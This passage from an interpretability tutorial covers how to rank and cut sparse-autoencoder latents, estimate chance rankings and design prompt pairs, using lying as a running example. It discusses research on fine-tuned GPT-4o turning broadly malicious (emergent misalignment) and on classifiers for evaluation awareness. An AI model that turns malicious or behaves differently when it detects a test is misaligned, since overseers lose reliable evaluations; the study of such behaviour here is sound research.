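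The simplest precaution is to leave the start token out of the pooling. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7%, because massive activations also occur on other tokens. For such models, Delisle and Tan suggest dropping every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred across training runs. But a squared cosine of 0.01 is a cosine of 0.1, so the rule could also drop a target latent that is slightly aligned with that direction.

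## Where the ranked list is cut

Surface cues, shared context and dense latents can all push the target latent down the list, and the search misses it if it falls below the cutoff. A researcher who reads only the first 50 latents can't tell whether the target is in 97th place or missing from the dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues found relevant latents at about that depth when they had Claude 3 Sonnet complete the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", for which the answer is Sacramento. They removed latents one at a time and measured how much each removal reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely alternative. The five largest effects came from latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all plausible steps towards the answer.

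Ranking by activation placed several of these steps far down the list. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active across the prompt, the California latent was 97th, and a latent for Los Angeles area codes was 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by attribution.

This ranking used activations on a single prompt, without subtracting those on a negative prompt. A negative prompt about a player from another state would probably have helped by cancelling the latents for basketball and the sentence's syntax, but it would also have cancelled the latent for capitals, which both prompts need. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, attribution mostly found latents for the words in the prompt or the answer. The example therefore shows that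 an important latent can rank this low, but not how often this happens.

Guo and colleagues give a similar case, also chosen after the fact. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An activation-based score selected 39 latents for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

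### What a list of 50 contains

Both examples measure a latent's effect on one answer. In *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, Gerlach (2026) instead counted how many of the top 50 latents under each ranking score were related to a concept. The concepts were sadness, joy, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Gerlach used Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and the activations on the last token of each text. GPT-5.2 then classified each latent as fitting the emotion or not, based on the tokens the latent promotes most. For joy, one accepted latent promotes "celebration", "celebrate" and similar words.

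| Ranking score | Relevant latents, average over six emotions |
|---|---|
| Mean activation difference | 16.5 |
| Firing-rate difference | 25.0 |
| Relative difference in strength when active | 6.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the firing-rate and strength scores | 21.5 |
| Power score, best setting | 27.8 |
| Best pair of scores, lists combined | 36.2 |
| All scores, lists combined | 49.5 |

The power score is Gerlach's own. If $\mu_i^+$ and $\mu_i^-$ are latent $i$'s mean activations on the two sets and $p_i^+$ is its firing rate on the positives, the score is

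$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-}{\mu_i^+}\,(p_i^+)^{\,n}$$

The fraction removes the latent's scale, and the exponent $n$ sets how much the firing rate counts. The best setting was $n = 0.2$. In the salesman example, the lying latent then scores 0.92, the dense latent scores 0.10, and even one of the five narrower lying latents scores 0.67.

The results depend heavily on the exponent. At $n = 0.01$, the average number of relevant latents fell to 12.7, probably because the firing rate then barely affects the score. A latent that fires on just one of 100 positive prompts and on no negatives would score 0.95, slightly above the lying latent's 0.94. At $n = 20$, the average fell to 7.2. Because the lying latent misses a tenth of the positives, it would then score only 0.11, about the same as the dense one.

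Ranking by mean activation difference put a third of the 49.5 relevant latents in the top 50, and ranking by the best single score put 56% there. Even the lower figure means about 16 relevant latents in the top 50 for an emotion, but at the same rate, a search for a concept with only one latent would miss it two times in three.

The number of relevant latents grew roughly linearly as Gerlach lengthened the list to 50, so at the cutoff the next latent was about as likely to be relevant as one near the top. If relevant latents had been concentrated at the top, the count would have levelled off.

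The gain from combining scores is hard to interpret because two lists of 50 can contain up to 100 different latents. If relevant latents were as common in the best single score's top 100 as in its top 50, that longer list would contain about 56 of them, well above the 36.2 from the best pair. Gerlach doesn't report results for a single list of matching length, so the gain might come from reading more latents rather than from using two scores.

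The total of 49.5 is also only an estimate. It leaves out any relevant latent that no score ranked in its top 50. The judge saw only promoted tokens, which show a latent's effect on the output but may not indicate what text activates it. The judge was also told to choose a minimal set without overlaps, so it may have rejected relevant latents that resembled others on the list.

### From two million latents to a thousand

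A longer list is practical if a program can test the latents before anyone reads about them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied versions of GPT-4o that became malicious on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about one, such as car maintenance. They ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, instead of comparing two sets of prompts, and calculated the change in each latent's average activation. They then averaged this change over nine fine-tuned models and ranked the latents from the largest increase down.

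Wang and colleagues kept the top 1,000 of their dictionary's 2.1 million latents, or about 0.05%. They steered the original model with each of these and had another model grade the answers. This left the ten latents with the strongest control over the misbehaviour. The table shows where these ten stood in the original ranking and in the one Wang and colleagues recomputed on examples from the fine-tuning data.

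| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

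A list of ten would only just have included the toxic persona latent, which had the strongest effect. A list of 50 would have contained two of the ten strong latents, and a list of 100 four. A list of 1,000 was probably long enough for this ranking, because strong latents seem to become rarer further down. If the ten were equally likely to appear anywhere in that list, the chance of finding none after 573rd place would be about 0.4%.

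In the right-hand column, the models and the dictionary are the same and only the texts have changed, yet the toxic persona latent has dropped out of the top 50 and two others out of the top 1,000. No fixed cutoff can be safe for every set of prompts. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was obvious. A less conspicuous concept could easily rank lower.

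Screening by steering, like attribution, can miss a latent that the model uses only to recognise lies. A program could find such a latent by testing each candidate on new examples, but somebody has to write those examples first.

The first 1,000 places also cover only one end of the ranking. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. Steering the misaligned models with some of these restored good behaviour. The most effective, which OpenAI named the "assistant persona" latent, was the one whose activation had fallen most. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

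A list of only the latents whose activation increased would omit this latent, however long the list was. Ranking by absolute difference would include it, but latents from both ends would then share the same limited number of places. The other nine most effective latents ranked between 66th and 950th from the bottom. Two of them were in the last 150 places before the cutoff, so there may well be other effective latents beyond it.

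In the salesman example, a latent for honest dealing might appear at the bottom of the ranking. The target latent could also appear there if the negative prompts were confessions.

### How high noise can rank

A longer list includes more latents unrelated to the concept. Some of them are there by chance, and researchers can estimate how high a latent can rank by chance alone.

Suppose that $m$ latents are active on the prompts and that none of them truly differs between the two sets. Their measured differences will still scatter around zero. With $n$ prompts in each set, the standard error of Cohen's d is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a given latent lands more than $t$ standard errors above zero is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, leaving out a factor that changes slowly with $t$. The largest of the $m$ values should lie near the point that only one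 latent is expected to exceed:

$$m\,e^{-t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$$

Multiplying by the standard error gives the largest d to expect from pure noise:

$$d_{\max} \approx \sqrt{2\ln m}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

For 16,384 latents, $t$ is about 4.4. With 10 prompts in each set, the top-ranked noise latent therefore has a d of about 2.0, well above the 0.8 conventionally considered a large effect. With 100 prompts in each set, its d is about 0.6.

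This slightly overstates the maximum. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper about random graphs, gives a more exact formula for independent normal values:

$$\sqrt{2\ln m} - \frac{\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\ln m}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For 16,384 latents, the formula gives 4.0 standard errors, or a d of 1.8 with 10 prompts per set and 0.56 with 100.

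Noise can also fill many places below the first. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves that, for any fixed $j$, the ratio of each of the $j$ largest of $m$ independent standard normal values to $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ tends to 1 as $m$ grows. There is still some gap at realistic sizes. Among 16,384 noise latents, the 50th largest lies about 2.7 standard errors above zero, while $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ is about 4.4.

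| Prompts in each set | Largest d from noise | 50th-largest d from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The right-hand column is roughly the d that a latent needs to enter the top 50 even when no surface cue or other real difference competes with it. With only 10 prompts per set, the lying latent's d of 3.2 is well above this. One of the five narrower lying latents, with a d of 0.6, would miss the top 50 because more than 1,400 noise latents would be expected to rank above it. With 100 prompts per set, that expected number falls below one. For a weak target, writing more prompts can therefore help much more than reading further down the list.

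Dictionary size $m$ has a smaller effect on the maximum because it appears inside a logarithm. Increasing $m$ from 16,384 to 2.1 million raises the maximum from 4.4 to 5.4 standard errors. But the number of noise latents above any fixed score grows in proportion to $m$, here by a factor of 128, so a weak target in a large dictionary may rank below thousands of them.

The calculation assumes that the latents' errors are independent and normally distributed. Real latents often fire together, but $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ is still an upper bound on the expected maximum of normal errors with the same spread, however they are correlated.

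The normal distribution is a worse fit. A latent that fires on 5% of all prompts would have to fire on at least seven of ten positives and no negatives to reach a d of 2, which almost never happens by chance. But estimates of a latent's spread from ten prompts per set are unreliable, and an underestimate inflates d. The figures for ten prompts are therefore only a rough guide.

Only latents that are active on at least one prompt count towards $m$, since the others score exactly zero. This can make $m much smaller with last-token pooling. Gerlach's SAE has about 100 active latents per input, so two sets of ten prompts could activate at most about 2,000 of its 131,072 latents. The largest d expected from noise would then be about 1.7.

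Researchers can also estimate the effect of chance from their own data. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this when searching for latents behind the philosophical vocabulary that small chat models use when asked what fascinates them. They compared answers that used this vocabulary with answers that didn't, and with recipes and other practical instructions, and kept the top 50 latents. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. They also resampled the answers 500 times and recorded how often each latent made the top 50. A latent that makes the top 50 in only half of the resamples is close to the cutoff, and a different sample might leave it out.

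The cutoff can also be set by error rate instead of by a fixed number of latents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents that imitate the statistical relationships among the originals but carry no extra information about the label. A latent stays on the list only if it scores higher than its copy by a margin chosen so that, on average, at most 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries. Of 512 latents tested for sentiment in a small Pythia model, 129 passed.

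The method limits how many useless latents it selects but not how many useful ones it misses, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no task-relevant signal doesn't follow. The 512 candidates were also chosen for high activity, so a rarely active sentiment latent would never have been tested.

A short list can still contain poor candidates. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for latents that help a model return to the topic after steering pushes it away. The search used a tool from the company Goodfire to compare answers that matched their questions with answers shuffled onto the wrong questions. Of the 26 latents used from the search, about half had effect sizes close to zero or in the wrong direction, so many would have misled a researcher examining them one at a time. Turning off all 26 did reduce the model's self-correction,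 so the list contained some useful latents.

### One concept spread over many latents

Splitting a concept across several latents lowers its rank, as with the five narrower lying latents. If $k$ latents split the concept equally, each has a raw difference of $1.7/k$. Cohen's d falls more slowly, because the activation of a latent that fires less often also varies less. Once the latents fire rarely, d shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

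When ten latents share the signal, each has a d of about 0.4. With 100 prompts in each set and 16,384 latents, about 30 noise latents should rank above each of the ten. A few surface cues, each with several latents, could then push all ten below 50th place, even though together they detect lying as well as the single latent did.

Splits of this size occur. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a yes-or-no property of position in a sentence-completion task that is spread over at least ten latents in GPT-2 small. Each latent fires on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme, and the sets hardly overlap. A researcher who found one of these latents on a list would be unlikely to work out how it related to position. *DECODE* (2026) uses the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where the boundary between two latents is arbitrary, such as when each responds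 to a random selection of mathematical terms.

Splitting helps the search in one way, by providing more latents to find. If each of ten latents for lying independently had a 50% chance of making the list, at least one would appear 99.9% of the time. But if the only one listed is a latent for lies about car repairs, the researcher might conclude that the dictionary represents only that kind of lie, when the other nine are just below the cutoff.

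The prompts also affect how much splitting matters. If every positive prompt is about a car salesman, a latent for lies in sales might fire on nearly all of them and rank high, while latents for other kinds of lie don't fire. With a varied set, latents for more kinds of lie can fire, but each specialised latent scores lower.

No cutoff can help with absorption. If a latent for sales fraud fires in place of the general lying latent, the lying latent scores zero. The texts that activate the lying latent most strongly can still look like a perfect match for lying, because absorption stops a latent from firing on some relevant texts without making it fire on irrelevant ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore warns against treating an inactive general latent as evidence that the information is missing. A more specific latent may represent it, and that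 latent may be high on the same list.

### Targets hidden by their labels

A researcher who skims the labels could miss OpenAI's assistant persona latent, just as they could miss the latent for Italy. It ranked first among the decreases, but GPT-5 summarised the web pages that activate it as "instructional explanatory content", which fits the pages but doesn't indicate the latent's role in a chat model.

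OpenAI identified this role from other evidence. In conversations, the latent was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and no other latent was more active there. Steering against it made answers whimsical and abstract, while steering towards it made them clear and practical. A researcher with only the label might have dismissed it as a writing-style latent.

Several of the latents Wang and colleagues found have similarly unhelpful descriptions. The one ranked 401st was labelled "mixed-genre textual corpus", which could describe almost anything. Promoted tokens aren't always more informative. The sarcastic advice latent promotes "align", "preferably" and "mission", among others, and a judge shown only such tokens, like Gerlach's, would probably not connect them with sarcasm.

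A specific label can also be wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested latents from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", apparently because it detects the letters "coff". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on exposure in photography. A third was supposed to represent discussions of climate change but was active on more than 96% of all tokens. If the activation of such a dense latent rose slightly in a set of texts about the climate, its label would make it look like a successful find.

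When a concept is split across several latents, their labels may not show which one to choose. Ronge and colleagues found five latents related to coffee in one layer, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". They wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured all five latents on all the terms. The latent with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five groups of terms. One latent, labelled as drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. These are small tests on selected latents, so they don't show how common such errors are.

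A label may also cover only part of what a latent does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma-2-2B with a latent whose strongest examples were disclaimers about being an AI. At one steering strength, the model stopped producing disclaimers and instead wrote coherent text as a collective "we", which the label gave no reason to expect.

Better labelling reduces the problem. When Jiang and colleagues relabel latents, they mark the tokens on which each latent fired and instruct the labelling model to use the text before those tokens too. This should help with latents that depend on context. But the new label still reflects the texts in the sample, and a latent can behave differently on the prompts used in the search. Where the latents near the top of the list fire in those prompts is therefore worth checking. A latent that fires exactly where the salesman makes his false claim deserves further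 tests, even if its label is irrelevant.

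## Designing prompt pairs

If every positive prompt uses the word "lied" and no negative prompt does, changing the prompts can separate the latent for lying from the latent for the word, but changing the score or the cutoff won't. The table compares four designs that differ in what they hold constant between the positive and negative prompts.

| Design | Example for lying | What can produce a high score |
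|---|---|---|
| Loosely matched texts | Court reports on fraud against ordinary news | Lying, or any difference in topic, style, length or vocabulary |
| Minimal pairs | The same sentence with "lied" or "talked" | Lying, or the changed word |
| Several negative sets | Lies against honest sales talk and against recipes | Anything that the lies share and the negatives lack |
| Crossed design | Lies and truths, each with and without the word "lied" | Lying, or a cue that the design doesn't vary |

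### Loosely matched texts

Comparing two existing collections of text takes the least work, and the texts usually cover a concept in more forms than a researcher would think of. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning texts with general writing, and then had to inject tokens to find out what their latents responded to.

Perfect separation between two sets of prompts can still be uninformative. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-14B to distinguish deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. They took each kind of question from a different benchmark, and the classifiers reached 100% accuracy. After they statistically removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to chance.

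Sahoo and colleagues attribute the separation entirely to format. But if "source" means the benchmark, as it seems to, a question's source also determines its kind. Removing everything the source predicts would then reduce any classifier to chance, even one that detected kinds of reasoning. Their steering experiment is better evidence, because it found no link between the separation and how the model reasons. No later correction can separate two variables that always occur together. Separating format from kind of reasoning would take, for example, deductive questions in several formats.

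### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ as little as possible, often in one word. The partner of "The salesman knew the engine was cracked, and he lied to the buyer about its condition" could be the same sentence with "talked" instead of "lied". Latents for cars, sales and cracks then cancel in the activation difference.

Pairing also reduces noise. If a latent's activations on the two halves of a pair have standard deviations $s^+$ and $s^-$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the difference is

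$$\sqrt{(s^+)^2 + (s^-)^2 - 2\rho\, s^+ s^-}$$

Suppose the dense latent has a standard deviation of 10 in both sets and a correlation of 0.95 within pairs. The difference then has a standard deviation of 3.2 across pairs, compared with 14.1 for unrelated prompts, and with 100 pairs the standard error of the mean difference falls from 1.4 to 0.3. The smaller standard error also makes differences in irrelevant latents easier to detect, so the dense latent's mean difference of 4 would now be more than 12 standard errors above zero.

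Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used minimal pairs to look for latents that detect ungrammatical sentences. The pairs came from BLiMP, a benchmark covering 13 grammatical phenomena, in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In six models, they ranked latents by mean activation difference, averaged over tokens, and set the top ones to zero. If these latents detect errors, zeroing them should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences without changing that of grammatical ones.

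For most phenomena, zeroing the top latents made ill-formed sentences more likely, and did so more than zeroing random latents. But it often affected well-formed sentences too. The table shows three phenomena in GPT-2, with the top 15 latents zeroed.

| Phenomenon | Change in log-likelihood, ill-formed | Change in log-likelihood, well-formed |
|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependency (as in "what she bought") | +0.59 | +0.20 |
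| Subject–verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 |

Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, passed all of Hardy and Padó's tests with statistical significance, and no latent was common to all 13 phenomena. One test was stricter than the question required, because the altered model had to prefer ill-formed sentences on average. Determiner–noun agreement failed this test, although zeroing the top latents shifted the model's preference towards ill-formed sentences by 0.14, compared with 0.01 for random latents. The result for subject–verb agreement is more damaging, because the top latents affected well-formed and ill-formed sentences almost equally, so they seem to matter for the sentence in general rather than for the error.

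Tight pairs are also hard to write. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) acknowledges this and evaluates its method on 27 ready-made concepts built from word pairs, such as the change from "accept" to "accepts". A one-word edit captures that concept because the concept is little more than the change to the word, but lying has no fixed form that could be edited in the same way.

### When the concept shrinks to the changed word

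Research on text classifiers shows that one-word edits can leave out features that also determine the correct label. Joshi and He studied training examples that people had minimally edited to reverse the label (*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, 2021). In one example, the first sentence says that two children are eating a pizza, and the classifier has to decide whether a second sentence follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence reverses the answer, but so would changing "two children" to "three children". If every edit changes the verb, the number of children is the same under both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it.

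Joshi and He tested this on a standard inference task with 1,400 training examples. A classifier trained on edits that insert words got 79.3% right on new edits of that kind. It got 55.0% right on edits that involve negation, compared with 69.3% for a classifier trained on ordinary examples. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, editing only some of the valid cues gives worse results than editing none if the edited cues carry less than about 77% of the signal, measured by squared length.

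A search has the same problem in a simpler form, because it scores each latent separately and a latent whose activation doesn't change within a pair scores zero. If every pair swaps "lied" for "talked", latents for knowing that the engine is cracked score zero, as do latents for anything else about lying that both sentences contain. The search then finds only latents that respond to the change of verb.

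Varying the edit avoids this. Some pairs could change the verb, others could change what the salesman believes while keeping his claim that the engine is sound, and the rest could change the claim while keeping his belief. If a third of the pairs use the word "lied", the latent for that word scores 1.67, just below the target's 1.7. But the new edits add cues of their own, such as "believed" and "sound". Joshi and He also found that people's edits strengthened a link between negation and contradiction already present in ordinary datasets. It therefore helps to count how often each word appears in each set before running the search.

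The sentence around the concept can be a cue too. An independent researcher ran ten abstract words, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone", through Gemma 3 270M and measured the overlap between the latents active for each group. Overlap is the number of latents active for both groups divided by the number active for either, so lower overlap means stronger separation.

| Text given to the model | Overlap |
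|---|---|
| Original frames, different for each group | 0.059 |
| Four generic frames, such as "Tell me about limestone" | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The word alone | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences containing the word | 0.325 |

The original frames separated the abstract and concrete words most strongly. The frame for abstract words mentioned a "nuance of the debate" and the frame for concrete words mentioned "components", so the frames also differed in abstractness. The two groups remained fairly distinct without these frames, so the frames amplified a real difference rather than creating it. The Wikipedia figure is not directly comparable because it uses activations on the word itself instead of the last token.

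Varying the frame also showed which latents depend on it. Of the stable latents, those that favoured the same group in at least four of the five frames, 57 favoured concrete words and 18 favoured abstract ones. A single-frame search for abstractness would therefore be more likely than one for concreteness to pick up latents that respond to the frame. About 30% of the stable latents seemed to track accidental features of the word list, which changing the frame can't remove. One responded to the letter "m", which several of the concrete words contain.

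### Several negative sets

Comparing the positives with more than one negative set can expose latents that respond to only one of the differences. In the salesman example, the second set could be the prompts in which he "could have lied" but told the truth.

| Latent | Against original negatives | Against "could have lied" | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lied" | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
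| Dense latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lying (the target) | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The average still ranks the latent for the word above the latent for the concept. The minimum eliminates the word latent, but it nearly eliminates the target latent too, because the prompts in the second negative set also evoke the concept of lying.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used an average of this kind in their search for latents behind the philosophical vocabulary of small chat models. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 40 prompts, of which 20 were introspective questions and 20 asked for practical instructions. They then sorted the answers into three pools:

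- Pool A: answers to introspective questions that contain at least one noun from a short list.
- Pool B: answers to the same questions that contain none of these nouns.
- Pool C: practical instructions, also without these nouns.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the list consisted of eight nouns for mental or philosophical categories, and the pools held 1,633, 367 and 1,994 answers. Comparing A with B holds the questions constant. Comparing A with C brings in a different subject. Each comparison gives latent $i$ a mean activation difference, $D_i^{AB}$ or $D_i^{AC}$. The researchers standardise each difference by subtracting its average over the whole dictionary, $m$, and dividing by its standard deviation over the dictionary, $\sigma$. The latent's score is the average of the two results:

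$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_i^{AB} - m^{AB}}{\sigma^{AB}} + \frac{D_i^{AC} - m^{AC}}{\sigma^{AC}}\right)$$

Standardising puts the two comparisons on the same scale, but it doesn't correct for the scale of each latent, so latents with large activations keep their advantage. A latent can also rank highly because of one comparison alone, since standardised differences of 20 and 0 average to 10. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe their top 50 as latents that distinguish A from both other pools, but a high average doesn't guarantee this.

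The top of the ranking was stable. In the layer used for Qwen, the 12 highest-ranked latents were in the top 50 in all 500 bootstrap resamples, and the 95% interval for the rank of the leading one, a latent for the philosophy of mind, was first to second.

The permutation test covered only the raw difference between A and C. The largest difference in the real data was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. The latent with the 31.55 difference ranked only 15th on the combined score, and the top-ranked latent had a difference of 11.87.

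Shuffling individual answers probably underestimates the differences that chance can produce, because up to 100 answers come from the same prompt and resemble one another. In the worst case, where all the answers to a prompt activate the latents equally, each group contains only about 20 independent examples, and chance differences would be nearly ten times larger. The largest chance difference would then be about 14, more than the top-ranked latent's difference but still well below 31.55. Shuffling whole prompts between the introspective and practical groups would show how large chance differences actually are.

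A bigger weakness is that pools A and B are defined by vocabulary, so any latent for the listed nouns will distinguish them. Pool C can't rule out such latents because it lacks the nouns too, and the permutation test can't because shuffling the pool labels breaks their link to both the words and whatever the words express. This matters less for Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who wanted to know what drives the vocabulary, than it would for someone looking for introspection. In Gemma-2-2B, pool B also had only 47 answers, which makes its comparison with pool A unreliable.

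### Crossing the concept with the cue

Adding negative sets leaves the positives unchanged, and in the salesman example all of those contain "lied". A crossed design also adds lies without the word, so that concept and cue vary independently:

| | With the word "lied" | Without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "The salesman knew the engine was cracked, and he lied to the buyer about its condition." | "The salesman knew the engine was cracked, and he told the buyer it was in perfect condition." |
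| No lie | "The salesman knew the engine was cracked and could have lied to the buyer, but he told her the truth." | "The salesman knew the engine was cracked, and he told the buyer about the damage." |

Let $\mu_{zc}$ be a latent's mean activation in a cell, where $z$ is 1 for a lie and $c$ is 1 if the word is present. The three effects are

$$\text{concept} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{11}-\mu_{01}) + (\mu_{10}-\mu_{00})\big]$$

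$$\text{cue} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{11}-\mu_{10}) + (\mu_{01}-\mu_{00})\big]$$

$$\text{interaction} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{11}-\mu_{01}) - (\mu_{10}-\mu_{00})\big]$$

The concept effect is the average of the difference a lie makes when the word is present and the difference a lie makes when the word is absent. The interaction is half the gap between those two differences. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) gives the same definitions for medical trials that test two treatments at once.

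The concept and cue effects add up to $\mu_{11}-\mu_{00}$, the score from a simple comparison of lies that use the word with truths that don't. The crossed design separates the two effects. The table shows both effects for invented means. It includes the target twice because the result depends on how the target responds to "could have lied".

| Latent | Lie, word | Lie, no word | No lie, word | No lie, no word | Concept | Cue | Interaction |
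|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lied" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Target, ignores lies not told | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Target, responds to them | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| "Lied" only in a real lie | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ranking by the concept effect puts the target above the word latent in either case. It also puts the latent in the last row above the target, even though that latent never fires on a lie that doesn't contain the word. Both the interaction and the difference between the two cells without the word, $\mu_{10}-\mu_{00}$, reveal the problem. That difference is 1.7 for the target in both versions and zero for the other two latents.

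A researcher could therefore run the search on the word-free cells alone, but only if the cue is one that a text can omit. Every prompt has some length and format, so the design has to include more than one level of each. The word-free lies also introduce new words, such as "perfect".

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to whole activation vectors. Its two variables are whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model judges it to be correct. With each coded as +1 or −1, written $o$ and $s$, it models the vector as

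$$x = \alpha\, o\, v_1 + \beta\, s\, v_2 + \eta\, o s\, v_3 + \text{noise}$$

The correctness effect over the four cells is $2\alpha v_1$ and the self-judgement effect is $2\beta v_2$. The interaction cancels in both, because $os$ is positive once and negative once on each side of the subtraction. A latent like the one in the last row of the table, which fires at 5 only when both variables are +1, still contributes to both effects as well as to the interaction, because its activation in this coding is $1.25\,(1 + o + s + os)$.

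Devbunova's data on evaluation awareness cover all four combinations of context (a test or ordinary use) and format (benchmark or casual), so the same formulas apply. The table gives the share of prompts that her classifiers labelled as tests and the resulting effects in percentage points.

| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary, benchmark format | Ordinary, casual format | Context effect | Format effect |
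|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 2 | 97 |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100% | 7.2% | 0% | 96 | 3 |

Training on all four cells instead of two almost exactly reversed the two effects.

Rewriting prompts to fill a cell can add new cues. In some of Devbunova's multiple-choice rewrites, the model that rewrote the prompts had added an answer. The original classifier labelled 55% to 70% of the rewrites as tests with these answers left in, and 94% to 95% after she removed them, so the answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

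A crossed design needs no more prompts than a simple one. With 50 prompts in each of four cells, the researcher still compares 100 lies with 100 truths, and the standard error of the concept effect is the same as with two sets of 100 if the activations vary equally within each cell. If the cells differ in size, the researcher should average the cell means rather than all the prompts, or the cue will again be partly confounded with the concept.

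Crossing many cues is less practical because each one doubles the number of cells, so five cues and the concept would need 64. The alternative is to assign the less important cues at random. With 100 prompts per set and a cue present in about half of them, the share of prompts containing the cue will typically differ between the sets by about 7 percentage points. For a latent that responds to the cue at strength 5, this shifts the activation difference by about 0.35, which is small next to the target's 1.7.

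### A control edit for verb agreement

Delisle and Tan built a particularly well-matched set of prompts to test whether a few latents control verb agreement. In a phrase like "The key near the cabinets", the subject "key" determines whether the next word should be "is" or "are", and "cabinets" is a distractor. Changing "key" to "keys" changes the correct verb, while changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" changes a noun's number but leaves the correct verb the same. A latent for plural nouns should react to both edits, but a latent for the subject's number should react only to the first.

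Combining ten sentence templates with 40 subjects and 20 distractors, each in the singular and plural, produced 32,000 prompts. Only examples with the same number of tokens and corresponding words in the same positions were kept, so length and word order can't explain a difference in activation.

The prompts within each pair are closely matched, but the pairs differ from one another, which eases the conflict between close matching and variety. A latent for the word "keys" with an activation of 5 would be active for only one of the 40 plural subjects, so its mean difference between plural and singular subjects would be about 0.125. A latent for plural subjects in general would keep its full mean difference.

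Delisle and Tan used the prompts for interventions, not for ranking latents by mean activation difference. They copied the activations of five latents from an edited prompt into the original. They counted an intervention as successful if copying from the subject edit changed the model's preferred verb and copying from the distractor edit didn't. The distractor edit left the preference unchanged in at least 98% of prompts, so the control rarely affected the outcome. It could matter more in a search, where subtracting each latent's response to the distractor edit from its response to the subject edit would remove latents for plural nouns. In a search for latents related to lying, the main edit could replace a true claim about the engine with a false one, while the control edit replaces a true claim about the paint with another true one.

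### Several kinds of example

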